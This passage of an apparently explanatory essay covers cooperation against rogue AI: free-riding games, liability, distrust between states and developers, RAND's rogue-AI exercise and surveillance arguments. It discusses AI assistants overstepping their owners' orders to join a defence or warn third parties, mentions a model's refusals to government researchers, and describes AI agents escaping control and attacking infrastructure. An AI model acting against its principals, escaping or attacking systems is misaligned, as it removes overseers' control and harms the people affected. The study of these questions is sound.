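| Cost | The hospital pays for power and staff, and may need the computers if the attack reaches it | Payment, and the right to take the computers back at once |
| Patients' data | The logs show whose records the staff opened | Sharing only the attackers' addresses, or a daily count of suspicious events |
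| Liability | If the group harms an innocent company, that company may sue everyone who helped | Legal protection, or a promise from the group to cover the loss |
| Retaliation | A rogue AI that has ignored the hospital may attack it for helping | Anonymous help, and a promise of support if an attack follows |
| Doubt | The last two alarms were false | Evidence that the assistant can check against the hospital's own logs |

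She may also refuse because most of the benefit would go to other people. Suppose that helping costs her hospital $20,000. If the threat is real, her help saves her own hospital $100,000 and saves ten hospitals, including hers, a total of $1 million. If she considers only her own hospital, she should help when the threat has at least a 20% chance of being real. If she considers all ten, she should help when the chance is at least 2%. If her assistant correctly puts the chance at 10%, she will refuse if she considers only her own hospital, and a more accurate estimate won't change her mind.

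### Free riding and assurance

A simple free-riding game shows why owners might stay out of a common defence. Ten owners each decide whether to join. Joining takes 3 points from an owner and gives every owner 1 point, including the one who joins. Each owner who joins therefore loses 2 points by doing so, while the group as a whole gains 7. If all ten join, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7 points, but an owner who stays out while the other nine join gets 9.

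In the assurance game, the defence works only if all ten owners join. It is then worth 5 to each owner and still costs each one 3. The table shows one owner's net gain in both games.

| Other owners who join | Free riding: joins | Free riding: stays out | Assurance: joins | Assurance: stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

In the free-riding game, staying out leaves each owner better off by 2, whatever the others do. Trust doesn't help, because an owner who is certain the other nine will join has just as much reason to stay out as one who expects none of them to join. To make joining the better choice, somebody has to pay owners more than 2 to join or fine them more than 2 for staying out.

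In the assurance game, "all join" and "none join" are both stable, since no owner gains by changing course alone. Owners who expect the others to join will want to join too, without payment or threats. But joining is the better choice only if the chance that all nine others join is above 60%. If an owner thinks each of the others is 90% likely to join, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine join is only 39%, so the owner should stay out. The owner would have to be about 94.5% sure of each one.

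Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, found a similar pattern among airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline, as Pan Am did over Lockerbie in 1988. In their example with two airlines, a bomb costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys one of its own planes, and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline.

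If the other airline screens, screening prevents an expected loss of 200, so it is worth the 185 it costs. If the other doesn't, screening prevents an expected loss of only 180, because some of the planes it would save are lost to transferred bags anyway. So either both airlines screen or neither does. Each would lose 185 if both screened and an expected 280 if neither did, so they can get stuck in the worse outcome even though neither gains by free riding. Kunreuther and Heal note that computer networks have much the same structure, since a hacker who reaches one machine can often compromise the rest.

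A few committed members may be enough to get everyone out of the worse outcome. With ten airlines and the same figures, Kunreuther and Heal's formula implies that once three airlines commit to screening, the other seven save money by joining. But if screening cost 195 instead of 185, seven airlines would have to commit first.

### How the owners' efforts combine

Whether owners face free riding or a lack of assurance depends partly on how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares three cases, building on results that the economist Jack Hirshleifer published in 1983. Under "total effort", everyone's combined work counts, as when hospitals pool their computers to search for a rogue AI. Under "weakest link", only the smallest effort counts, as when a rogue AI can enter a shared network through its worst-protected member. Under "best shot", only the largest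 effort counts, as when one cloud provider can end an attack by itself.

When protection depends on the owners' total effort, the owner with the most to gain per dollar spent does all the work, and the others do none. Suppose a day of defensive work costs $10,000. A hospital that would lose $1 million in a successful attack keeps working as long as another day lowers the chance of that attack by more than 1 percentage point. A bakery that would lose $100,000 needs a reduction of at least 10 points to justify the same expense. By the time the hospital stops, another day lowers the chance by only about 1 point, so the bakery has no reason to contribute.

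In Varian's model, adding more identical owners doesn't increase the total effort they volunteer, even though it raises the amount that would be best for the group. Many good AIs therefore can't be counted on to outweigh a few bad ones through numbers alone, at least when the defence depends on the sum of everyone's contributions.

In the best-shot case, where protection depends only on the best single effort, one owner does all the work. This needn't be wasteful, since nine hospitals gain little by repeating what one cloud provider has done. But the provider may have little at stake even if it could do the job most cheaply, and a hospital may then struggle to do it at much greater cost.

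When a shared defence is only as strong as its weakest member, the owner who gains least per dollar spent sets the level of protection for everyone. A hospital has no reason to guard a network it shares with a bakery more carefully than the bakery does, because a rogue AI will come in through the bakery. If all the owners are alike, the best outcome they can reach voluntarily is also the best for the group, so they only need to agree to aim for it. If their costs differ, a larger group is less reliable because it is more likely to include an owner who finds protection very expensive.

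People in experiments behave roughly as these models predict. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games. They also note that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts, which gives some hope for a real emergency. But unlike a volunteer in an experiment, a hospital director is spending the hospital's money and answers to its board.

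Divided owners may also encourage the attacker. When Varian adds an opponent to the model, the opponent gives up if the defender has more at stake, relative to how burdensome each side finds effort. Otherwise the defender has to do as much as it can while the attack continues. Ten equal owners acting as one would have ten times the stake of any single owner, so an alliance might deter a rogue AI that none of its members could deter alone.

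### What companies do in practice

The evidence from threat-sharing groups is thin and mostly old. *Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs* describes industry sharing centres, based on a 2012 source, as having had "varied but limited success". Members hesitated to share sensitive information, and data moved more slowly than between organisations that dealt with each other directly. That was before the 2015 Act gave American companies legal protection for sharing.

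Economic theory suggests that legal protection isn't enough. In the model from *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, sharing lets each company reach the same level of security for less money. But without incentives to share, each company tries to free-ride on the others' security spending and keeps its own information to itself. Most indicators in the US government's automated exchange system come from government agencies, which fits this prediction but also fits the explanation that companies fear blame. The difference matters because free riders need a reward or a penalty, while companies that fear blame need protection from lawsuits and regulators.

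*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on free riding among AI agents. Three cooperators and three free riders chose how much to put into a common pool. The pool grew by half and was split equally among all six, so a contributor got back only a quarter of each unit it put in. Agents could also pay to punish one another. A language model revised each side's written rules 30 times, and the free riders' score rose from 0.18 to 0.78, level with the cooperators'. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the free riders had to learn to contribute something to avoid punishment.

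The study is weak evidence that punishment works, because its score rewarded good use of the pool and its main result comes from a single run. When the researchers rewarded the free riders only for lowering the cooperators' score, the free riders held that score to about 0.2. Agents that follow their incentives this closely would probably copy their owners' free riding too.

### What the assistant may do after a refusal

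The hospital's assistant can tell the director how her refusal is likely to harm her hospital and others. It can also try to persuade her, most usefully by asking for less. She might agree to share the attackers' addresses but not the logs, or to lend a quarter of the hospital's computers once nine other hospitals have done the same. Honest persuasion is part of serving her well. If the assistant exaggerated the danger or hid the chance of a false alarm, it would be making the decision for her while appearing to leave it to her.

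A hospital's AI assistant can also refuse harmful orders. If the director told it to send false logs to other hospitals, or to delete evidence that the police had asked for, it should decline. But a right to refuse doesn't entitle it to join the common defence when the director has ordered it to stay out. Declining to send false logs only requires it to do nothing, while joining would require it to use the hospital's computers against the director's wishes.

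Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The models may decline a task as conscientious objectors, but Anthropic asks them to rule out, for now, reporting their principals' misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because it doesn't yet trust the models' judgement enough. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police is a reason for that caution.

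Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue for "law-following AI", which would refuse to break the law even on its principal's orders. Such an AI would refuse to help a company hide a dangerous escape if doing so were illegal. It would do much less for joint defence, because the law rarely requires anyone to join. Most US states impose no general duty to rescue a stranger. France and Germany can punish a person who fails to help somebody in danger when helping would be safe. But a hospital director with 300 patients could reasonably say that lending out her computers wasn't safe.

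The law could go further and give AI assistants a duty to third parties, as doctors and lawyers already have in some cases. In 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Similarly, an assistant at one hospital that found a rogue AI's plan to shut down another hospital's ventilators might have to warn that hospital, even if its own hospital's director objected. The warning might barely inconvenience the director and could save many lives, so a rule requiring the assistant to keep quiet is hard to defend.

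The main objection is that an AI that joins a common defence without its owner's permission is no longer under the owner's control. The owner can't tell whether it is disobeying to save lives, because an attacker has fooled it, or because it has aims of its own. Even a well-meaning AI can wrongly conclude that a catastrophe is happening. Suppose a million assistants each have a duty to override their owners in a catastrophe, and each makes this mistake once in 1,000 years on average. Together they would wrongly override their owners about 1,000 times a year. If many run on the same model, one convincing hoax might cause them all to do so at once.

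The objection is strongest against an assistant that decides for itself when its duty applies and what it requires. A law could fix a narrow duty in advance, such as sending a named victim a short warning that contains no patient data, with a copy to the director. She would know about the duty when she bought the assistant, much as a patient can know that a therapist's confidentiality has limits. She could still switch the assistant off, but she might be held responsible for doing so. This would be a reasonable compromise for warnings, but it works badly for lending computers or entering somebody else's system, where a mistake does more damage and the assistant would need to keep acting against her wishes.

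### Changing the owner's answer

If the assistant shouldn't join on its own, somebody has to give the director a better reason to agree. In the free-riding game, a subsidy of slightly more than 2 would persuade each owner to join. Paying all ten would cost a little over 20, far less than the 70 they would gain together. But if the money comes from the owners themselves, each will prefer that the others pay, so they need either a compulsory levy or an outside donor. OpenAI acts as a donor by subsidising access to its cyber models, although the subsidy helps organisations defend themselves and doesn't oblige them to defend anybody else.

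An insurer could also pay owners to join. Suppose insurers cover the owners' losses, and each owner who joins the defence reduces every owner's claims by 1. An owner would want a discount of at least 3 to join. An insurer that covers only that owner saves 1 and won't offer the discount, but one that covers four or more of the ten owners saves at least 4 and can gain by offering it. Insurance therefore works better when a few large insurers dominate the market or when competing insurers agree on common terms, though such an agreement may raise its own antitrust questions. In an earlier version of their work, Kunreuther and Heal conclude that insurance and liability won't necessarily produce an efficient outcome. They say that getting everyone to adopt security measures takes regulation, taxes or a coordinating body such as an industry association.

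The right liability rule depends on how the owners' efforts combine. If the defence depends on their total effort, Varian recommends making the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply liable for all of the harm. That party might be a cloud provider, which could switch off a rogue AI's rented computers much more easily than a hospital could trace them.

This rule fails when the defence is only as strong as its weakest link, because every owner then has to make an effort, and one who expects full compensation has no reason to make one. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, under which a court or regulator sets a standard of care and only owners who fall below it pay. The standard also helps in an assurance game, because each owner can use it to judge what the others are likely to do.

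A mandate can remove the option of free riding and reassure owners who would join if they could count on the rest. The EU's NIS2 directive already requires hospitals and other essential services to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't make them lend computers or AI to anyone. Requiring them to share a daily count of suspicious events would be a modest extension, but requiring them to lend computers would be much harder to justify, because a regulator can't easily know which ones a hospital will need on a given night.

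Contracts can provide assurance without a new law. If owners agree to pay only once all ten have signed, nobody risks paying for a defence that doesn't work. The same clause can help in the free-riding game. Because the agreement collapses unless all ten sign, an owner who refuses forgoes a gain of 7 instead of saving 2. But any one owner can then block the agreement, perhaps to demand a larger share of the benefits. Requiring only eight signatures removes that veto, although each owner will hope to be one of the two who benefit without paying.

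American electricity companies have long dealt with cost more directly. After a storm, they send repair crews to one another under mutual-aid agreements, and the company that receives the help usually pays for it. Before any attack, hospitals could make a similar agreement that settles payment, legal costs and the right to withdraw. The director could still refuse in a particular crisis, but she would have fewer reasons to.

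### What companies promised in 2026

On 27 August 2026, the day after OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, more than 100 organisations backed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* puts the number at nearly 130, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike.

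The signatories want every organisation to make cyber defence an immediate priority and fix its most dangerous weaknesses. They call on security companies to share threat intelligence and tested response plans, and on governments to coordinate the response and pay to protect essential services that can't afford it themselves. They also want developers of the most advanced AI to provide models, money and practical help, and to make their agents traceable.

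Most of this would help each organisation protect itself, even if nobody else cooperates. The parts about sharing come closer to joint defence, but they are voluntary. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments. The appeal for public money also came at an awkward time, because the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff by about a third the year before (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*).

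Signing costs nothing, so a company that doesn't intend to help can sign too. A signature therefore changes nothing in the free-riding game and gives only slight reassurance in the assurance game. Promises that cost money are better evidence. OpenAI has made three, according to SecurityWeek. It will subsidise access to its cyber models, let companies test their defences with approved partners and report weaknesses privately, and keep publishing security tools and findings.

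The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, covers each company's control of its own models rather than a common defence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to stop them from hacking into other systems. At each company, an internal team will check those controls, an outside auditor will assess them and an independent board committee will oversee the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. It also sets no common testing method and names no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

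The accord became more specific at a meeting on 3 December, when the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the accord has no penalty for missing them.

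If the companies keep these promises, they may lower the chance that a rogue AI escapes. The accord is much less help in fighting one that has escaped. It makes each company responsible for "its own technology", and none of its four layers requires a company to warn a victim, lend computing power or help contain a competitor's model.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could in time include rules for helping one another. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between developers to slow the pace of AI.

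The hospital director would need a much more specific promise. For example, each signatory could agree to lend a fixed amount of computing power within a day of a confirmed attack, once 20 others had agreed to the same, and to cover the legal costs of any hospital that joined in. Neither the letter nor the accord contains such a promise.

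## Why would rival developers and states distrust each other's defenders?

An owner who wants to help may find that nobody will give its defender access. Suppose a rogue AI has spread through the computers that run a country's power grid, and a rival country offers to send its own defender AI to remove it. The defender would need administrator access to the grid's control systems, which it could also use to copy the grid's plans or leave behind a hidden program that causes a blackout years later. The country under attack can't easily tell whether the offer is sincere.

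### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, even if it has no wish to attack them. The others respond with similar steps, and everyone may end up in more danger. A government that builds AIs to hunt rogue AIs across foreign networks may mean only to protect itself, but its rivals will see a force that can break into their networks.

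Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. It is worst when attack has the advantage and the preparations look alike. When defence has the advantage and looks different, peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming others. Experts disagree about whether AI favours attack or defence in cyberspace, but the preparations do look alike, since an AI that can find flaws to repair can usually find flaws to exploit.

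Suppose a rival offers to help a country remove a rogue AI, and the country has no other way to get help. If removing the AI would save the country $10 billion and a program hidden by the rival would cost it $100 billion, the country should accept only if it thinks the chance of sabotage is below 10%. The rival's clean record may not bring that estimate low enough, because the rival might have been waiting for this opportunity.

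The rival could instead offer help that is easier to inspect.

| Help offered | What the receiving country can do | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| A list of hostile addresses and program fingerprints | Compare the list with its own logs | False entries may lead it to block its own systems |
| A removal tool with its source code | Read the code, test it on a spare machine and have its own staff run it | Inspectors may miss a well-hidden flaw |
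| A foreign defender AI with remote access | Record the AI's commands and cut its connection | The AI may spy or do damage before anyone notices |

The list and the tool make defence easier to distinguish from attack, which eases the dilemma. But inspection takes time and skilled staff, and it works badly if the tool contains an AI model. Inspectors can read ordinary code line by line, but they can't reliably predict a model's behaviour from the billions of numbers inside it. A rival that studies the tool may also learn how to evade it.

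### RAND's robot insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. The four groups had 50 players in all: seven current or former senior US officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The organisers invited officials from the intelligence agencies and the departments that handle defence, foreign affairs, finance and trade.

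Each session lasted two hours. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises the president in a crisis. In the first turn, they learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. Nobody told the players who was responsible, and their advice depended heavily on whom they suspected.

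| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, for no known reason. In all four runs, the players wanted to strike back at the agents, and their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also said in every run that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and that a back channel to Beijing set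 up beforehand would help. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the world's phone and data networks, so the governments would also need a secure way to talk.

The players thought it would be very difficult to rush forces towards Taiwan while asking China for close cooperation against a rogue AI. It would be harder still if a president followed the warlike advice in the first week, because in the second he would have to ask for help from a government he had just threatened. Players were more inclined to respond aggressively when they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, and early in a rogue AI attack nobody would know. They also wanted ways to deter hostile states from exploiting the crisis, and China might well mistake these for preparations to attack it.

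Some measures made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. The players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The United States could do most of this on its own territory, which would be unlikely to alarm China.

The exercise is better evidence of what American officials would worry about than of what governments would do. All the players were on the American side, so the results can't show whether China would cooperate. Two-thirds of them were analysts, and none faced the pressure of a real attack. Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between runs. They worked from notes of the discussions and report how many groups raised a point, but not how many players agreed with it. They call their results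 an initial view.

The exercise also made attribution too easy, because the players eventually received firm confirmation that AI agents were responsible. A real rogue AI could plant evidence against China, and officials might still be arguing about it weeks later. After the July 2026 attack, OpenAI and Hugging Face took a week to identify the source even though neither was trying to mislead the other.

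### Distrust between developers

AI developers face a commercial version of the dilemma. Suppose one developer's agents have broken into a rival's servers, and the developer offers to send a defender AI to remove them because it knows its own models best. The rival has good reason to refuse, because the servers may hold its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to develop it.

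A competitor can also imitate a model without breaking in, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. If defenders from rival developers questioned one another thousands of times an hour during an attack, the answers could be useful training material. Limiting the answers to addresses, times and program fingerprints would remove most of their value to a copier, but it would also prevent defenders from explaining their reasoning to one another.

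Developers also have reason to doubt one another's safety claims, which often rest on their own tests, as does OpenAI's figure for how rarely GPT-6 Cyber goes out of bounds. Outside checks are possible, even by a competitor. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Shortly before publication, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its Claude models for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, which suggests that such cooperation can continue during a commercial dispute. But testing public models reveals little about unreleased ones that a developer may be using internally.

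A warning from a rival may also look self-serving. If a developer shuts down its best model because a competitor says the model has escaped, some of its customers may move to that competitor. An independent examiner can help, as METR and Redwood Research did with the July attack, although their investigators started work only after it was over.

It is harder still for a developer to admit that its own agents caused an incident. Suppose that admitting it would cost the developer $50 million in lost business and damages, while keeping quiet and being found out would cost $200 million. If the developer cared only about money, it would keep quiet whenever the chance of discovery was below 25%. Making agents traceable raises that chance, and smaller penalties for a prompt admission reduce the cost of admitting fault. OpenAI named its own models as the attackers within a day of confirming the link,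 but Hugging Face by then held traces leading to OpenAI, so keeping quiet would have been both wrong and risky.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer and its own government can also distrust each other. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to insist on "any lawful use" in its contracts with AI companies.

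According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days on 24 February to accept the new terms, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March he determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

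The Department of War says it must be able to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. It fears that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence, which included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms. Anthropic says it wanted assurances on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the government unlawfully punished it for its views.

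Hegseth relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found the designation under one of them to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but held that the law applies to a company's conduct, regardless of its motives. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

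The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

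The dispute matters for joint defence because each side feared what the other could do with the same model. The appeals court accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. Any organisation whose defender AI runs on another company's model has a similar worry. It could ask for a fixed copy that the developer can't change remotely, but the copy would keep its built-in refusals and fall behind newer models. A developer that gives up its contractual limits must rely on the law and the government's restraint to prevent uses it considers dangerous.

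The quarrel also leaves the department with fewer defenders to choose from. If a rogue AI attacked its networks, a contractor couldn't use Claude to help remove it, however good Claude was at the work. A government that won't accept AI on these terms from Anthropic, an American company subject to American courts, is unlikely to accept it from a rival state.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

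At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, something like the back channel that RAND's players had wanted. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the two governments' statements are similar, except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where China says AI.

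Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel on 10 November as a way to give rapid warnings of serious incidents (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). When President Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen nine days later, he said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

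When it announced the US-China channel for AI incidents, the White House did not specify when it would start, which incidents would justify a message, or what information the two sides would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). In November Bessent still described the channel as a plan, and by late that month neither government had reported using it.

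A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel. Even with these measures, the US government could not have warned anyone in early July 2026 that OpenAI's agents were getting out of control, because OpenAI's leaders hadn't understood that this was happening.

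Officials may also suspect the wrong party at first. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). But the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models, and Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate them. A cabinet member with Bessent's view might favour the warlike option in RAND's first turn before anyone examined the evidence.

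In the same interview, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in AI's military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. If the agreement applied to a military defender AI entering another country's power grid, a person would have to approve the mission, which would slow the defence but might reassure the other country.

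### What a hotline can't prove

The best-known crisis hotline, between Washington and Moscow, opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between the two governments. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, during the Six-Day War, and the United States sent planes towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leaders that the planes were going to investigate. Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could check his explanation by watching what the planes did.

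An AI attack is much harder to watch from outside. Suppose agents from an American company break into Chinese hospitals, and Washington uses the new channel to say it was an accident. It could send the agents' instructions and logs as evidence, but these might reveal how an American model works, and Beijing might suspect that someone had edited them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks a hotline could be a step in the right direction but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack wasn't under way.

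Washington could announce the exact minute it would shut the agents down. If the attack stopped at that minute, Beijing would have good evidence that the Americans could control the agents, but not that the attack had been an accident. A digital signature could prove that the message came from Washington without proving that it was true.

A government can also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China declined a call from the American defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, argue that the two governments should get used to talking before an emergency. If they regularly reported small incidents to each other, each could compare the other's reports with its own logs and learn how far to trust them. A state planning a deception could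 report honestly for years, but doing so would give away useful information.

Relations between the US and China may not permit much more than this for now. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow.

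America's allies have more cooperation to build on. In November 2024, AI safety institutes and similar bodies from nine countries and the EU formed an international network without China. Its members have since jointly tested AI agents for leaks of private data, fraud and cyber skills. These tests give the institutes shared methods and personal contacts that would help in a crisis, but the network has no authority to send one member's defender AI into another's systems.

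Allies also spy on one another. In 2013 the German government said it had information that American intelligence might have monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Germany remained in NATO and kept exchanging intelligence with the United States, so distrust doesn't rule out cooperation between allies. But it probably limits what help they will accept. A list of hostile addresses is much easier to accept than a foreign AI agent with administrator access.

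## Does joint defence require watching everyone?

A list of hostile addresses can include only those that some defender has seen. If a rogue AI runs only on computers that no defender watches, even allies who trust one another completely will have nothing to share about it. The obvious remedy is to watch every place where a rogue AI could run, which might mean watching every computer and perhaps every person.

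### The case for watching everything

The best-known argument for surveillance on this scale concerns dangerous inventions in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have collected all the world's glass and batteries, and the threat of prison would not have deterred the few people willing to die destroying a city.

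His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve the gravest problems between states, and motives vary so widely that some people would destroy civilisation if they could. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

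Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need policing good enough to stop anyone who starts preparing mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make every state take part. Making people kinder wouldn't be enough, because in the worst cases a single attacker could succeed. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers examine anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The system would take years to build, but the warning might come only hours or days before an attack, so states might have to build it before they knew they needed it.

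Applied to AI, the argument needs four premises:

1. A single rogue AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Once it attacked, defenders could not stop it in time.
3. It could prepare the attack on almost any computer.
4. Watching all those computers would reveal it early enough.

If all four are true, a rogue AI could hide on any unwatched computer. A hospital's defender AI could watch the hospital perfectly and still fail to protect its patients if a rogue AI prepared elsewhere and shut down the power station.

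### Which premises are in doubt?

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson objects in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he has not seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm. He also warns against basing policy on extreme cases. It is hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that stronger government would prevent against an unlikely one it would cause, such as a cruel ideology permanently capturing a world government. The lack of a past trend is only mildly reassuring about AI, though, because a rogue AI would be a new kind of attacker.

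In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) contrasts that hypothesis with the "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that technologies that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even with today's weak policing. He thinks many technologists treat this view as obvious without arguing for it. He also points out that nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern all possible future technologies.

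Buterin's case for cleaner air and better sensors challenges the second premise because it implies that people could limit the harm from an attack they had not foreseen. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a less hopeful view of defence in general, warning that some future technologies may be much easier to use as weapons than to defend against.

AI differs most from Bostrom's imaginary bomb on the third premise, because the chips that run the strongest AI models are far less common than glass and batteries. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems outside human control. A cybersecurity director told them that a system as capable as a leading model needs at least eight to 16 specialised chips, and that some designs need 72 or more. Bostrom favours narrower monitoring where dangerous work depends on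 special equipment. He suggests, for example, that a few closely supervised companies could make DNA to order so that nobody needs a private machine.

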